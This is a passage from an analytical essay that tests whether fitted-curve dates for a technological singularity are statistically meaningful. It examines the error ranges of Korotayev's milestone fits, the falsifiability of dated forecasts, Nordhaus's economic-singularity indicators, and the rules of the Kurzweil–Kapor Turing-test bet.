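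However, the match between the two factors follows from what was already known. A population that follows a hyperbola with its pole in 2027 doubles each time the years left before 2027 halve. If a list has its pole at about the same date and the remaining time shrinks by Panov's factor of 2.67 at each milestone, the population must grow by a factor of about 2.67 between milestones. The same would be true of a list whose compiler had spaced the milestones by habit. Population growth is good evidence that human history sped up until about the 1960s, but it cannot show that the intervals between the first cells, the first mammals and the first apes belong to the same acceleration.

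Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, considered whether the Weber–Fechner law could explain the pattern. Under this law of perception, equal ratios feel like equal steps, so the step from 100 to 200 years ago would feel as large as the step from 1 million to 2 million. Korotayev accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but maintains that real acceleration is the main explanation for both lists.

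He may be right. But if perception alone can produce a hyperbola, as he concedes, then finding one in a list of remembered events is not enough to show that history accelerated, however high the R². The argument needs evidence that does not depend on anyone's judgment of what was important.

### What would separate the two explanations

Comparing lists compiled at different times is a way to test whether selection produces the curve. If it does, newer lists should give a later pole. If history itself is accelerating towards 2029, old and new lists should give roughly the same year. Lists from around 2000 are little use for this test because they were compiled so close to the supposed pole.

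A list compiled in 1900 would be much more informative. Korotayev's curve puts about one milestone in the nineteenth century. A compiler in 1900 who chose one event for each halving of the time remaining until then would have put entries at about 1800, 1850, 1875 and 1888. The fitted pole would have fallen near 1900, or perhaps a few decades later if he left out the most recent years as Modis did. A list from 1950 would test the same thing, but with a smaller gap between the predictions. Compilers in 1900 had no reliable dates for the early Earth because radiometric dating came later, but that would hardly matter, since only the recent entries fix the pole.

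Cutting the existing list off at 1900 is no substitute for a list made in 1900. Modis chose the remaining entries with a century of hindsight, and many events that seemed important in 1900 no longer did by 2000.

In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams calculated a date for the singularity from human history. Korotayev mentions this in a footnote and remarks on how close the date came to 2027. But Adams obtained two dates from two versions of his calculation. One was 2025, as we would expect if the acceleration were real, and the other was 1921, only twelve years after he wrote. Because these dates support opposite conclusions, his work can't settle the question. The test needs many old lists, gathered without regard to the dates they give.

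The other remedy is to select events by a mechanical rule instead of human judgement. A researcher could fix the rule before looking up any dates, such as counting the first fossil of every new order of animals, and then check whether the intervals shrink as the curve requires. The rule would have to set the same threshold for every age. It would also need a correction for lost evidence, because old rocks are scarcer than young ones and most early tools of wood or hide have rotted away. Without that correction, the rule would find fewer events in the distant past, and the intervals would shrink towards the present for the same reason as in a list compiled from memory.

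## How uncertain the fitted date is

Korotayev gives 2029 as the pole of the Modis–Kurzweil list without an error range, but the list fits almost as well with a pole anywhere from about 2002 to 2074. A reader who sees only "2029" can't tell whether an uneventful 2035 should count as a surprise. The agreement between 2027 and 2029 also looks far more impressive if the reader assumes each date is accurate to a year or two.

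### Only the last few milestones fix the pole

If the pole moves from 2029 to 2079 while C stays at 2.054, the interval that the curve predicts after the 1950 milestone grows from 38 to 63 years. The interval after the Renaissance milestone of 1461 grows by only 9%, the one after the invention of agriculture by less than half a percent, and the one after the extinction of the dinosaurs by about one part in a million. The real intervals typically differ from the curve by about a fifth, so the older milestones can't be used to distinguish the two poles.

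In a least-squares fit, a milestone's influence on the pole depends on the square of how far its calculated value shifts when the pole moves. By that measure, with C held fixed, the 1950 milestone has about 67% of the influence, the 1900 milestone 25% and the 1775 milestone 6%. The other 23 together have less than 2%.

The late intervals also disagree with each other. With C held at 2.054, the poles needed to match single intervals exactly are up to 39 years apart for the last three milestones and up to 800 years apart for the three before them:

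| Milestone | Interval to the next, in years | Pole it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 437 BCE | 997 | 1611 |
| 560 CE | 901 | 2411 |
| 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

Poles calculated from older intervals scatter more widely because those intervals are longer, so the same percentage error covers more years. A 20% error in a thousand-year interval, for example, is 200 years. The 84.4-million-year interval after the first flowering plants implies a pole 34 million years from now.

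### How to find an error range

Statisticians who model stock-market bubbles have faced the same problem. In their model, the price climbs ever faster towards a "critical time", when its growth rate becomes infinite and a crash is most likely. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (Filimonov, Demos and Sornette, 2016) gives a method for estimating a range for that date instead of a single best value.

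Their starting point is a method called profile likelihood. The analyst fixes a candidate date, refits all the other adjustable numbers, and records the misfit, which is the sum of the squared errors. After repeating this for many candidates, the analyst compares each misfit with the smallest one:

relative likelihood = (smallest misfit / misfit at this candidate)^(n/2)

Here n is the number of data points. The best candidate scores 1, and a candidate that scores 0.1 makes the observed data a tenth as probable as the best one does. The formula assumes the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

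Applying this to the 26 intervals of the Modis–Kurzweil list, with errors measured in logarithms, gives:

| Candidate pole | Best C | Best exponent β | R² | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.76 | 0.994 | 0.9986 | 0.07 |
| 2029 | 2.07 | 1.004 | 0.9989 | 0.99 |
| 2060 | 2.36 | 1.011 | 0.9988 | 0.30 |
| 2080 | 2.54 | 1.015 | 0.9986 | 0.06 |
| 2100 | 2.70 | 1.019 | 0.9984 | 0.01 |

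The misfit is smallest for a singularity date of about 2031, but it is less than 0.1% larger for Korotayev's 2029. A standard test at the 95% level rejects any date whose misfit is more than about 19% above the smallest, which leaves the years from about 2002 to about 2074. R² stays between 0.9987 and 0.9989 throughout that range, so a reader can't tell from R² alone how uncertain the date is.

The true range is probably wider. Filimonov and colleagues point out that a plain profile treats the other adjustable numbers as if they were known exactly at each candidate date, which can make the result look too precise, and they add a correction. In a milestone list, neighbouring intervals also share a milestone, so their errors are not independent. The calculation is also valid only if the true curve has a pole.

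A simpler check is to leave out one milestone at a time and fit the rest. Removing a milestone from the middle of the list merges the intervals on either side of it. The best pole then moves as follows:

| Milestone left out | Best pole |
|---|---|
| None | 2031 |
| Milky Way, first stars | 2030 |
| Renaissance (1461) | 2028 |
| Industrial revolution (1775) | 2029 |
| Modern physics (1900) | 2048 |
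| DNA structure, nuclear energy (1950) | 2085 |
| Internet, human genome (1995) | 2005 |

Leaving the Internet off the list would give a fitted date of 2005, and leaving off the 1950 entry would give 2085. A historian could reasonably make either change, since Korotayev himself doubted many of the choices.

The milestone dates are also uncertain. The 1950 entry covers events from the Second World War to Sputnik, but moving it to 1945 or 1957 changes the best pole by only about a year, because the move lengthens one interval and shortens the next by the same amount. The final date matters more because only one interval depends on it. The list dates the sequencing of the human genome to about 1995, although the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. Using 2003 for the last milestone moves the best pole from 2031 to about 2043.

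A full analysis would vary all the dates at once, drawing each at random from within its error range and refitting the curve thousands of times. That would require an error estimate for every date, but Modis's clusters give only rough estimates for the recent milestones, some of which rest on a single date.

### Why a wrong pole can still fit well

A later pole leaves more years ahead of every milestone, so the curve gives longer intervals. Raising C shortens them again, but it also shortens the ancient intervals, which were already right. A slightly larger exponent β lengthens those. In the table of candidate poles, C and β therefore rise together as the pole moves later, and the fit gets only slightly worse.

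An assumption about one parameter therefore affects the ranges of the others. If β is fixed at 1, as in Korotayev's simplified formula, the upper end of the 95% range for the date falls from about 2074 to about 2058, while the lower end barely moves. A physical theory that required β to be exactly 1 would justify the narrower range, but rounding 1.003 down to 1 does not.

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) studied this trade-off in market crashes in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*. They call a model "sloppy" if its misfit depends heavily on some combinations of its adjustable numbers and hardly at all on others. They fitted the bubble formula to the 834 days before the 1987 crash of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. The formula has seven adjustable numbers because it adds oscillations that speed up towards the critical time. The misfit curved more than a billion times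 as sharply along one combination of numbers as along another, and the critical time was among the sloppiest of the seven. Adding or removing a single data point can change whether the method diagnoses a bubble.

They then tested the method on 1,000 artificial series generated from the formula itself, with noise like that of 1987, so they knew the true critical time. The average fitted time converged on the true one about 60 trading days ahead. But a forecaster has only one series, and for a single series the standard deviation of the fitted date was about half the time left. The 95% range therefore ran from the day of the forecast to a date twice as far away as the true one. That ratio applies to one model and one level of noise, so it can't be transferred to milestones, but history is also a single series, so the error in a date fitted to it can't be averaged out either.

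Brée and colleagues also criticised the practice of moving the start and end of the data and treating the spread of the results as the uncertainty. A poorly constrained parameter will always change when the data change, but not necessarily by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. The same problem arises when milestones are left out, so the spread from 2005 to 2085 shows how sensitive the pole is but is not a 95% range.

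Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, responded to such difficulties by simplifying the formula and plotting the misfit against the critical time. They wrote that the older fitting procedures always produce some result, so getting one is no reason to trust it. Their version made the best fit much easier to find, but the data may still be too uninformative to determine the critical time, as in a later example from the Shanghai stock market. The index peaked on 12 June 2015. Using data from the 180 days up to that date, Filimonov and colleagues found two good fits, one with a critical time of 18 June and a misfit of 0.0604, and the other with a critical time in early July and a misfit of 0.0597. The later date was only 1.56 times as likely as the earlier one, which they considered too small a difference to choose between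 them.

The errors also do not always go in the same direction. In *Computational LPPL Fit to Financial Bubbles* (2010), the best fit almost always put the critical time too late on one set of artificial series and too early on another set with strong oscillations. So there is no standard correction for a fitted date.

The fitted date becomes more uncertain the further the data lie from the pole. Sornette and Johansen note in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that fits of this kind are very sensitive to noise and to how far the data lie from the critical time. The data for their own crash predictions ended at most a few months before that time. By contrast, the last complete interval in the Modis–Kurzweil list ends 34 years before 2029.

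In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted a plain curve with a pole to population and economic data and called the results "highly degenerate". Many solutions had typical errors within a few percent of each other. With the pole left free, world population from the year 0 to 1998 gave a pole at about 2078 and an exponent of 1.9, whereas the population fit of 1960 had given 2026.87 and 0.99. Part of the difference comes from the extra forty years of data, in which growth slowed, but the much larger exponent also allows a later pole. Two American stock indices gave almost identical poles, 2067 and 2068, with exponents of 1.3 and 0.27, so even matching dates can come from very different curves.

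To narrow the date down, they added oscillations like those in the bubble model, since a fit can use the timing of the waves, and got 2052 ± 10. That range excludes 2078, the date they got from population without the oscillations, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty about which formula to use.

### Different curves, different futures

Everything so far assumes a curve with a pole, but other curves can match the same past data and predict different future values. A logistic, or S-shaped, curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential and then levels off. Suppose both start at 1 and the logistic has a ceiling of 1,000. When the exponential has doubled five times and reached 32, the logistic is at 31. Up to that point, the two could not be told apart using measurements with a 5% error. After five more doublings, the exponential is at 1,024 and the logistic is at 506. After another five,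 they are at 32,768 and 970.

The milestone data show the same problem. Modis found that his exponential and logistic curves fit the milestones about equally well except at the most recent point, but one predicted the next milestone in 2009 and the other in 2033.

A curve without a pole has fitted the history of world output better than a hyperbola. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes how the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a few exponential phases. The phases correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Hanson's model allows for another jump to faster growth during this century, but growth stays finite on every date. The model also has more adjustable numbers than a simple hyperbola, so it is unclear how much credit its better fit deserves.

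Information criteria are meant to answer that question. The best known is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, after the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike. For a least-squares fit it is

AIC = n × ln(misfit / n) + 2k

where ln is the natural logarithm and k is the number of adjustable quantities. A lower score is better. Each additional number costs 2 points, so it must improve the fit by more than that to be worth including.

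For the Modis–Kurzweil list, letting β vary instead of fixing it at 1 lowers the first term by only 0.3 and adds 2 to the penalty, so AIC supports Korotayev's decision to drop the exponent. AIC also moderately favors fitting the pole, as he did, over fixing it at 2000, the year from which Modis counted back. Fixing the pole removes one adjustable number, which lowers the penalty by 2, but it raises the first term by 5.7, so the score is 3.7 points worse. This counts against the idea that the curve simply points to the year in which the compiler was working. It is weak evidence for 2029 in particular, because a pole in 2040 scores nearly as well.

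AIC counts only the parameters adjusted during the fit, not choices the analyst made beforehand, such as which list to use. Korotayev had a good reason for his choice of list, but the score would be the same if he had tried ten lists and kept the one that fit best.

The fitted date also depends on the stretch of history used. The starting point matters little here, since Modis reports that dropping his first two milestones barely changed his curves, but ending the list in 1950 moves the best-fitting pole to 2005. The date also depends on the scale on which errors are measured, which explains the gap between Panov's 2004 and Korotayev's 2027. AIC can't show which scale is right, because it can compare only models fitted to the same data on the same scale.

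Sandberg warns that people inclined to believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try models that contain one. If they publish only the fits that work, the published scores can be misleading as a whole even if each one is correct.

### The dates side by side

Comparing the dates that different authors have obtained shows the effect of these choices. Korotayev mentions calculations by Henry Adams, the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko, and Rein Taagepera, who used estimates of world economic output. Sandberg adds one by Gerald Hawkins, based on just five "mindsteps", or shifts in human thinking, and one by Laurent Nottale and colleagues, based on economic crises. The data and methods vary, but every author extrapolated an accelerating pattern to a date at which it must end.

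| Author and year | Data | Date | Passed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Human history | 1921 or 2025 | Yes, both |
| Taagepera, 1976 | World economic output | 2005 | Yes |
| Grinchenko, 2001 | Turning points of evolution | 1981 | Yes |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Population, output and share prices | 2052 ± 10 | No |
| Nottale and colleagues, 2001 | Economic crises | About 2080 | No |
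| Hawkins, 2002 | Five mindsteps | 2053 | No |
| Panov, 2005 | Panov's list | 2004 ± 15 | Yes |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Panov's list | 2027 | No |
| Korotayev, 2018 | Modis–Kurzweil list | 2029 | No |

Even without Adams, the dates run from 1981 to about 2080. Korotayev's two poles and the population pole of 2026.87 are close together, but they stand out less beside the other dates. Neither of the two error ranges includes 2027 or 2029, and Panov's, ± 15 years, ends in 2019. Each range describes the uncertainty within one method, and the differences between methods are larger.

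Adams died in 1918, before either of his dates arrived. Grinchenko published his date twenty years after it had passed, so it was never a forecast. He interpreted the years after 1981 as a period of slowing evolution. Panov's date, 2004, had also passed when his article came out, and he soon began studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

Korotayev reads his poles as turning points and allows the change to come decades before the pole. He places it in 1973 for both world population and the world economy, and considers Grinchenko's date of 1981 a good match. Johansen and Sornette also read their pole as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. Population growth had peaked in 1970, about eighty years before their date, and they suggested that humanity might already have entered the transition. On these readings, nothing has to happen in the year of the pole.

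## What a dated claim must state before it can be tested

If a dated claim doesn't require anything to happen in 2029, an uneventful 2029 doesn't count against the fitted curve. Whether any other observation could count against it depends on what the forecaster has committed to.

### Claims that forbid something

The requirement that a claim rule out some outcome comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who, in Farnam Street's summary, made falsifiability the main criterion of a scientific theory.

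In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book about historical forecasts, Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law rules something out everywhere and at all times, so one counterexample refutes it. A statement about a trend describes only a rise or fall over a certain period. If the trend later stops, the statement is still true of that period, and no law has been refuted. Popper's example, published three years before von Foerster fitted his curve, was population growth, which may continue for thousands of years and then change within a decade.

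Korotayev's hyperbola could be either a law or a trend. He writes of "rigorous global macroevolutionary regularities", which sounds like a law, but the slowdown he describes since the 1970s would then refute it. If the hyperbola is a trend, the slowdown doesn't refute it, but a good fit to the past is then no reason to expect anything in particular in 2029. He could answer that the real law includes the turn from acceleration to slowing, though that law would need a different formula, because the fitted one contains no turn.

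Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, explains that forecasts from trends are unreliable because we rarely know all the conditions on which a trend depends, so we can't say how long it will last. A forecast that names its conditions is easier to test. In a preface that naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper accepted that social theories can be tested by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. He ruled out predicting history to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences it, and technology depends almost entirely on that growth. This seems too strict if it applies to every forecast about technology, since engineers predicted the falling price of computing for decades without knowing the designs that would bring it down. But Popper's argument is a good reason to give probabilities instead of certainties.

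No single outcome refutes a probability, however. If a forecaster gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2029 and it doesn't arrive, he can say that the unlikely outcome happened. Popper proposed that scientists agree beforehand to treat very improbable results as refutations. This works well when there are many forecasts to check. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, and only 12 of them happen. If his probabilities were right, the chance of 12 or fewer happening was about 1 in 2,400.

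A single forecast can still be compared with a rival one. Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 10%. If the event happens, the result favours the first forecaster by 8 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favours the second by 4.5 to 1. Scoring methods extend this comparison to long series of forecasts, so someone who offers one distant date should also make smaller forecasts that can be checked sooner.

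The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls such a test severe. Checking for a high R² is not a severe test of a law of history, because lists of random dates spread over the same range have an average R² of about 0.97. Asking whether AI matters more in 2029 than it did in 2019 is not a severe test of a 2029 date either, because people who reject the date also expect AI to matter more by then.

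### A working list

Before anyone can test a dated claim, its author should have stated seven things:

1. **A named quantity.** World output is a quantity, and so is the number of milestones in a century. "Technological change" is not.
2. **A measuring rule.** Two people who apply it separately should get the same number. For a milestone list, the rule has to say what qualifies as a milestone, or a compiler can keep the curve alive by finding new ones.
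3. **A date with a tolerance.** The 95% range for the Modis–Kurzweil pole runs to about 2074, so anyone who adopts that range can't be wrong about the date before then.
4. **Consequences due before the date.** An author who expects the curve to break down before its pole should give the last year in which it ought to hold.
5. **A rival forecast that differs.** If a simple continuation of recent growth predicts the same figures, those figures can't favour the claim.
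6. **A judge fixed in advance.** This can be a statistical office or a panel. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor fixes the judging of a Turing test.
7. **A statement of what would count as failure.** Without one, the author can explain away any result afterwards.

Few forecasts meet all seven requirements, and an informal one need not. But each missing item gives the forecaster a way to deny that the forecast failed, and if several are missing, no result is likely to show that it was wrong.

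### Four readings of 2029

People have given the year at least four meanings, which forbid different things:

| What happens in 2029 | What this forbids | What the author must still state |
|---|---|---|
| The milestone rate becomes infinite | Nothing observable in 2029, but intervals far longer than the curve gives in earlier years | The last year in which the curve should hold, and how large a miss is too large |
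| Change speeds up by orders of magnitude | A pace in the 2030s less than ten times that of the 2000s | Which pace, who measures it, and by what year it must have risen |
| The long acceleration ends and change slows | A pace that keeps accelerating for decades after 2029 | Which pace, and the earliest and latest dates for the turn |
| AI reaches human level | Reaching the end of 2029 with no machine that passes the agreed test | Which test, and who judges it |

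An infinite rate is impossible, so watching for one in 2029 would test nothing. Only the curve's earlier consequences offer a test.

An explosion is possible in principle, but a claim that growth will increase by "orders of magnitude" has to state what is growing. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades. Growth a hundred times as fast would be 300% a year, so output would quadruple every year. The same claim about the number of patents or the speed of computers would be much weaker.

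When human-level AI arrives depends almost entirely on how it is defined. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) gives a typical strict definition, which is a system that does any cognitive task better than the best human. On looser definitions, some of the foundation's scholars believed in January 2026 that human-level AI already existed in programs like Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. So a forecast of human-level AI for 2029 that doesn't define the term could have come true three years early or could still be far from coming true.

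Korotayev thinks the acceleration will end because world population left its hyperbolic curve in the early 1970s. In 2018 he saw no grounds for expecting population growth to speed up by several orders of magnitude by 13 November 2026, as the formula required. In his view, von Foerster's team had really discovered that a centuries-old pattern was about to reverse. Because he believes that population growth and the pace of history drive each other, he expects the pace of history to slow as well, and thinks it has already begun to do so. He quotes David LePoire, who attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in the physical sciences and the cost of protecting the environment.

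The argument is reasonable, but the milestone list can't confirm it, since its last entry is from about 1995. Part of the prediction also can't fail, because growth along any hyperbola has to end by its pole. A severe test would require the turn to come close to the pole. Korotayev puts the turn in population and world output in 1973, 56 years before the pole of the milestone list. If a gap that large is allowed, a pole in 2000 would also have passed the test.

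A claim about 2029 must specify whether the pace of change will explode or slow down. Either prediction could be wrong on its own, but no outcome would contradict a claim that allows both. A sharp rise in the pace would count as the explosion, and a fall would count as the turning point. Even a steady pace would fit, because LePoire describes the slowdown as a state in which change continues but "will not accelerate".

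Korotayev avoids this in his 2018 article by rejecting the explosion outright, but the wider literature does not. He criticises the Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan, who took the same kind of curve to mean that the speed of evolution tends to infinity around the middle of this century. Nazaretyan expected a transition more profound than the invention of farming or the rise of modern industry. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to claim that the curve predicted it.

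Korotayev has also given more than one date. In Technology Networks' *Have Technological Advances Peaked?*, an interview from the coronavirus pandemic, he said that a singularity "already occurred in 2018" and that we now live in a decelerating world. He expected a new wave of acceleration to begin around 2030 and lead to another singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

These dates rest on a study he co-wrote that divides history since 40,000 BC into four cycles of production. Hunting and gathering lasted 30,000 years, farming and trade 9,400, and commerce and industry 525. The fourth cycle, based on computing, began in 1955 and should last 135 to 160 years, ending between 2090 and 2115. Each cycle has six phases whose relative lengths stay the same, so the lengths of the early phases determine those of the later ones.

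In the interview, Korotayev named no measurement that changed in 2018, so it is hard to see what could show that the first singularity did not occur. The margin on his date for the second runs from 2076 to 2136. But he also made a forecast that can be tested without defining a singularity. He said that the world economy will do better in the 2030s than before, without regaining the level of the 2000s. If world output grows faster in the 2030s than it did in the 2000s, he will have been wrong, and anyone can check this in the early 2040s.

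### What the word refers to

Korotayev, Kurzweil and Jack Clark give different dates for the singularity without contradicting each other, because they use the word for different events. Korotayev puts one singularity in 2018 and means a slowdown. Kurzweil expects his in 2045 and means a merger of brains with computers. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the 2026 meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He means a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the discoveries that lead to better AI. The commentator deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, complains that nobody can declare such predictions wrong while the event has no clear criteria.

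Philosophers can put the complaint about the word "singularity" as a trilemma, a choice among three unwelcome options. If the word has its literal, mathematical sense, it refers to something that appears in equations but probably never in nature. For example, a rough formula for water circling a plughole divides a constant by the distance from the centre, so it gives an infinite speed there, which only shows that the formula leaves something out. If the word is a metaphor for a radical transformation, its supporters have to rely on trends such as the exponential growth of computing power, and an S-curve may fit the same data equally well. If the word has neither sense, claims that contain it are meaningless. On this argument, we should stop using the word.

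The objection to the literal sense is sound, and neither Kurzweil nor Korotayev would dispute it. The objection to the metaphorical sense is weaker, because that claim may be unproven but can still be tested by checking whether later data fit an exponential or an S-curve.

Thorstad partly solves this problem by requiring a singularity hypothesis to name a quantity and to claim that its growth will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity in human history. He argues against the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves, so his quantity is the systems' general intelligence.

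The three parts can each be defined in different ways, so a claim has to specify which definitions it uses. "Accelerating" can refer to absolute growth, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as one from 2 to 3, or to relative growth, where a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as one from 2 to 4. An exponential accelerates only in the absolute sense. Thorstad notes that a quantity growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow to call an explosion. Definitions also differ on the size of the discontinuity. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel require at least 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence, while the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

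Thorstad's scheme still lacks a date and a rule for measuring intelligence. In a footnote, he suggests measuring it by how efficiently a system learns new skills, an idea from the AI researcher François Chollet, perhaps using Chollet's set of abstract puzzles. But scores on the puzzles cannot exceed 100%, so they could not show that a machine had become a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

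### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economic growth is much easier to measure than intelligence. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, published in a journal in 2021), the economist William Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, then asked what the American economy should look like as it approaches that point.

In his model, whether growth speeds up depends on how easily information can replace other things. Computing gets cheaper very quickly, but people still need goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. If information is a good substitute for these, production shifts towards the inputs that improve fastest, and growth speeds up. Otherwise, they hold the economy back however good computers become.

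Nordhaus derived seven tests from this. He uses "capital" to mean the buildings, machines and software used in production. Capital's share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
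| Productivity growth speeds up | It had slowed | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Down 1.5% a year in the 1990s, but only 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Negative |
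| Information makes up more of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages rise faster | Up 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and even the two positive results place it far away. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. At the measured pace, the share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. The shift towards information capital would take more than a century.

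This is close to what the working list requires. The quantities have names, government statisticians measure them, and the signs should appear before the event. The extrapolation is the weak point, because Nordhaus extended the trends at their existing pace, while people who expect a singularity expect them to bend upwards. Since a hyperbola also grows slowly until it nears its pole, slow progress decades before the supposed date is weak evidence against an explosion. The same tests become more severe as that date gets closer. In an online discussion of the study, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant also objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data.

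Nordhaus considered whether official statistics might miss the benefits of free digital services. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of the economy, and he supposed that statisticians underestimated productivity growth there by 10% a year. In his 2015 paper, he put the resulting error in total productivity growth at 0.025% a year and dismissed it. However, 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times as much. That is still far too small to hide a singularity, but it is not negligible when productivity grows by only 1% or 2% a year.

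The tests now have a regularly updated successor in the AI indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched in June 2026. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six signs it takes from Nordhaus's 2021 version. It drops two because they are hard to measure and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because its direction is ambiguous. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but the lab points out that it might eventually fall if each unit of capital produces far more than before. The lab was right to remove it, because a sign that fits the hypothesis whether it rises or falls cannot be used to test the hypothesis.

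The tracker adds indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12, and judges them by a fixed rule. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates many possible later paths, assuming the trend went flat after 2010. It then ranks the real figure among the simulated ones. A figure in the lowest fifth is evidence against a transformation, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence for it, and anything higher is strong evidence.

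On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". The counts look suggestive, because if all 12 trends had gone flat, we would expect about two mild ratings and fewer than one strong rating. But the lab describes both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing a long upward trend, and its rule deliberately counts such persistence as evidence. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus measured it in 2015, so its strong rating is not a severe test of what AI has done since.

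A fixed rule is useful when the figures look exciting. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, estimated in Fortune (2026) that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the past decade. He took this as a sign that investment in AI was beginning to pay off, but wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Productivity growth still counted as neutral under his own lab's rule in July. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* also notes that output per hour rises when firms shed surplus hours after a downturn, even without new technology.

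The tracker sets no date by which its indicators must change, so it can't by itself refute a claim about 2029. Rival scenarios with dated figures would help. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides some for the American economy. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios illustrate a model and are not predictions, but they differ so much that we could distinguish them using ordinary statistics for 2030. Even the extreme scenario falls short of the 20% growth that Nordhaus required for a singularity.

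## Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 and the bet on it

Kurzweil forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Unlike the dates derived from fitted curves, his forecast has written rules for deciding whether it was right. He drew up the rules in 2002 with Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him. Machines have since done well in shorter and easier versions of the test, but those versions did not follow the bet's rules.

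### The rules

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) set a stake of $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat, and those two members choose a third person with a "middle ground" position. The committee then picks three judges and three human "foils" to compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, or eight hours per judge and 24 in all. The candidates may invent their life histories.

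The computer must pass two tests. In the first, each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and the computer must fool at least two of the three judges. In the second, each judge ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle of its three ranks, must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. If the judges rank the computer 4, 2 and 2, for example, its median is 2, so at least two foils must have medians of 2 or lower.

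Kurzweil wins if a computer does both before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins.

### What the rules leave to judgement

These terms meet most of the requirements for a testable claim. They include a measuring rule, a deadline, a rival forecast and a statement of what counts as failure. But they don't require anything to happen before the deadline, although Kurzweil can call for an early test if he finds the money for it.

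The rules also let the committee use its "best judgment" in appointing the judges and don't specify what the judges should know. The committee could therefore choose AI researchers who know how chatbots fail, or people who have hardly used one. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally, which seems to bar the judges from using software that detects AI text.

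There is a gap in the scoring as well. A session consists of at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes, but the rules don't explain how to combine the results. A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a machine imitates people so well that the judges can only rank the four candidates at random, and each judge calls just the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The computer then has a 56% chance of passing any one trial. Over three trials, its chances depend on what the committee requires:

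| Trials the computer must pass | Chance for a perfect imitator |
|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% |
| At least two of three | 59% |
| All three | 18% |

Kurzweil and Kapor can still fix this, because they may change the rules by agreement if a rule proves inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to what Turing intended (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*). They would do best to agree on the scoring before they see any votes.

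### How machines have done so far

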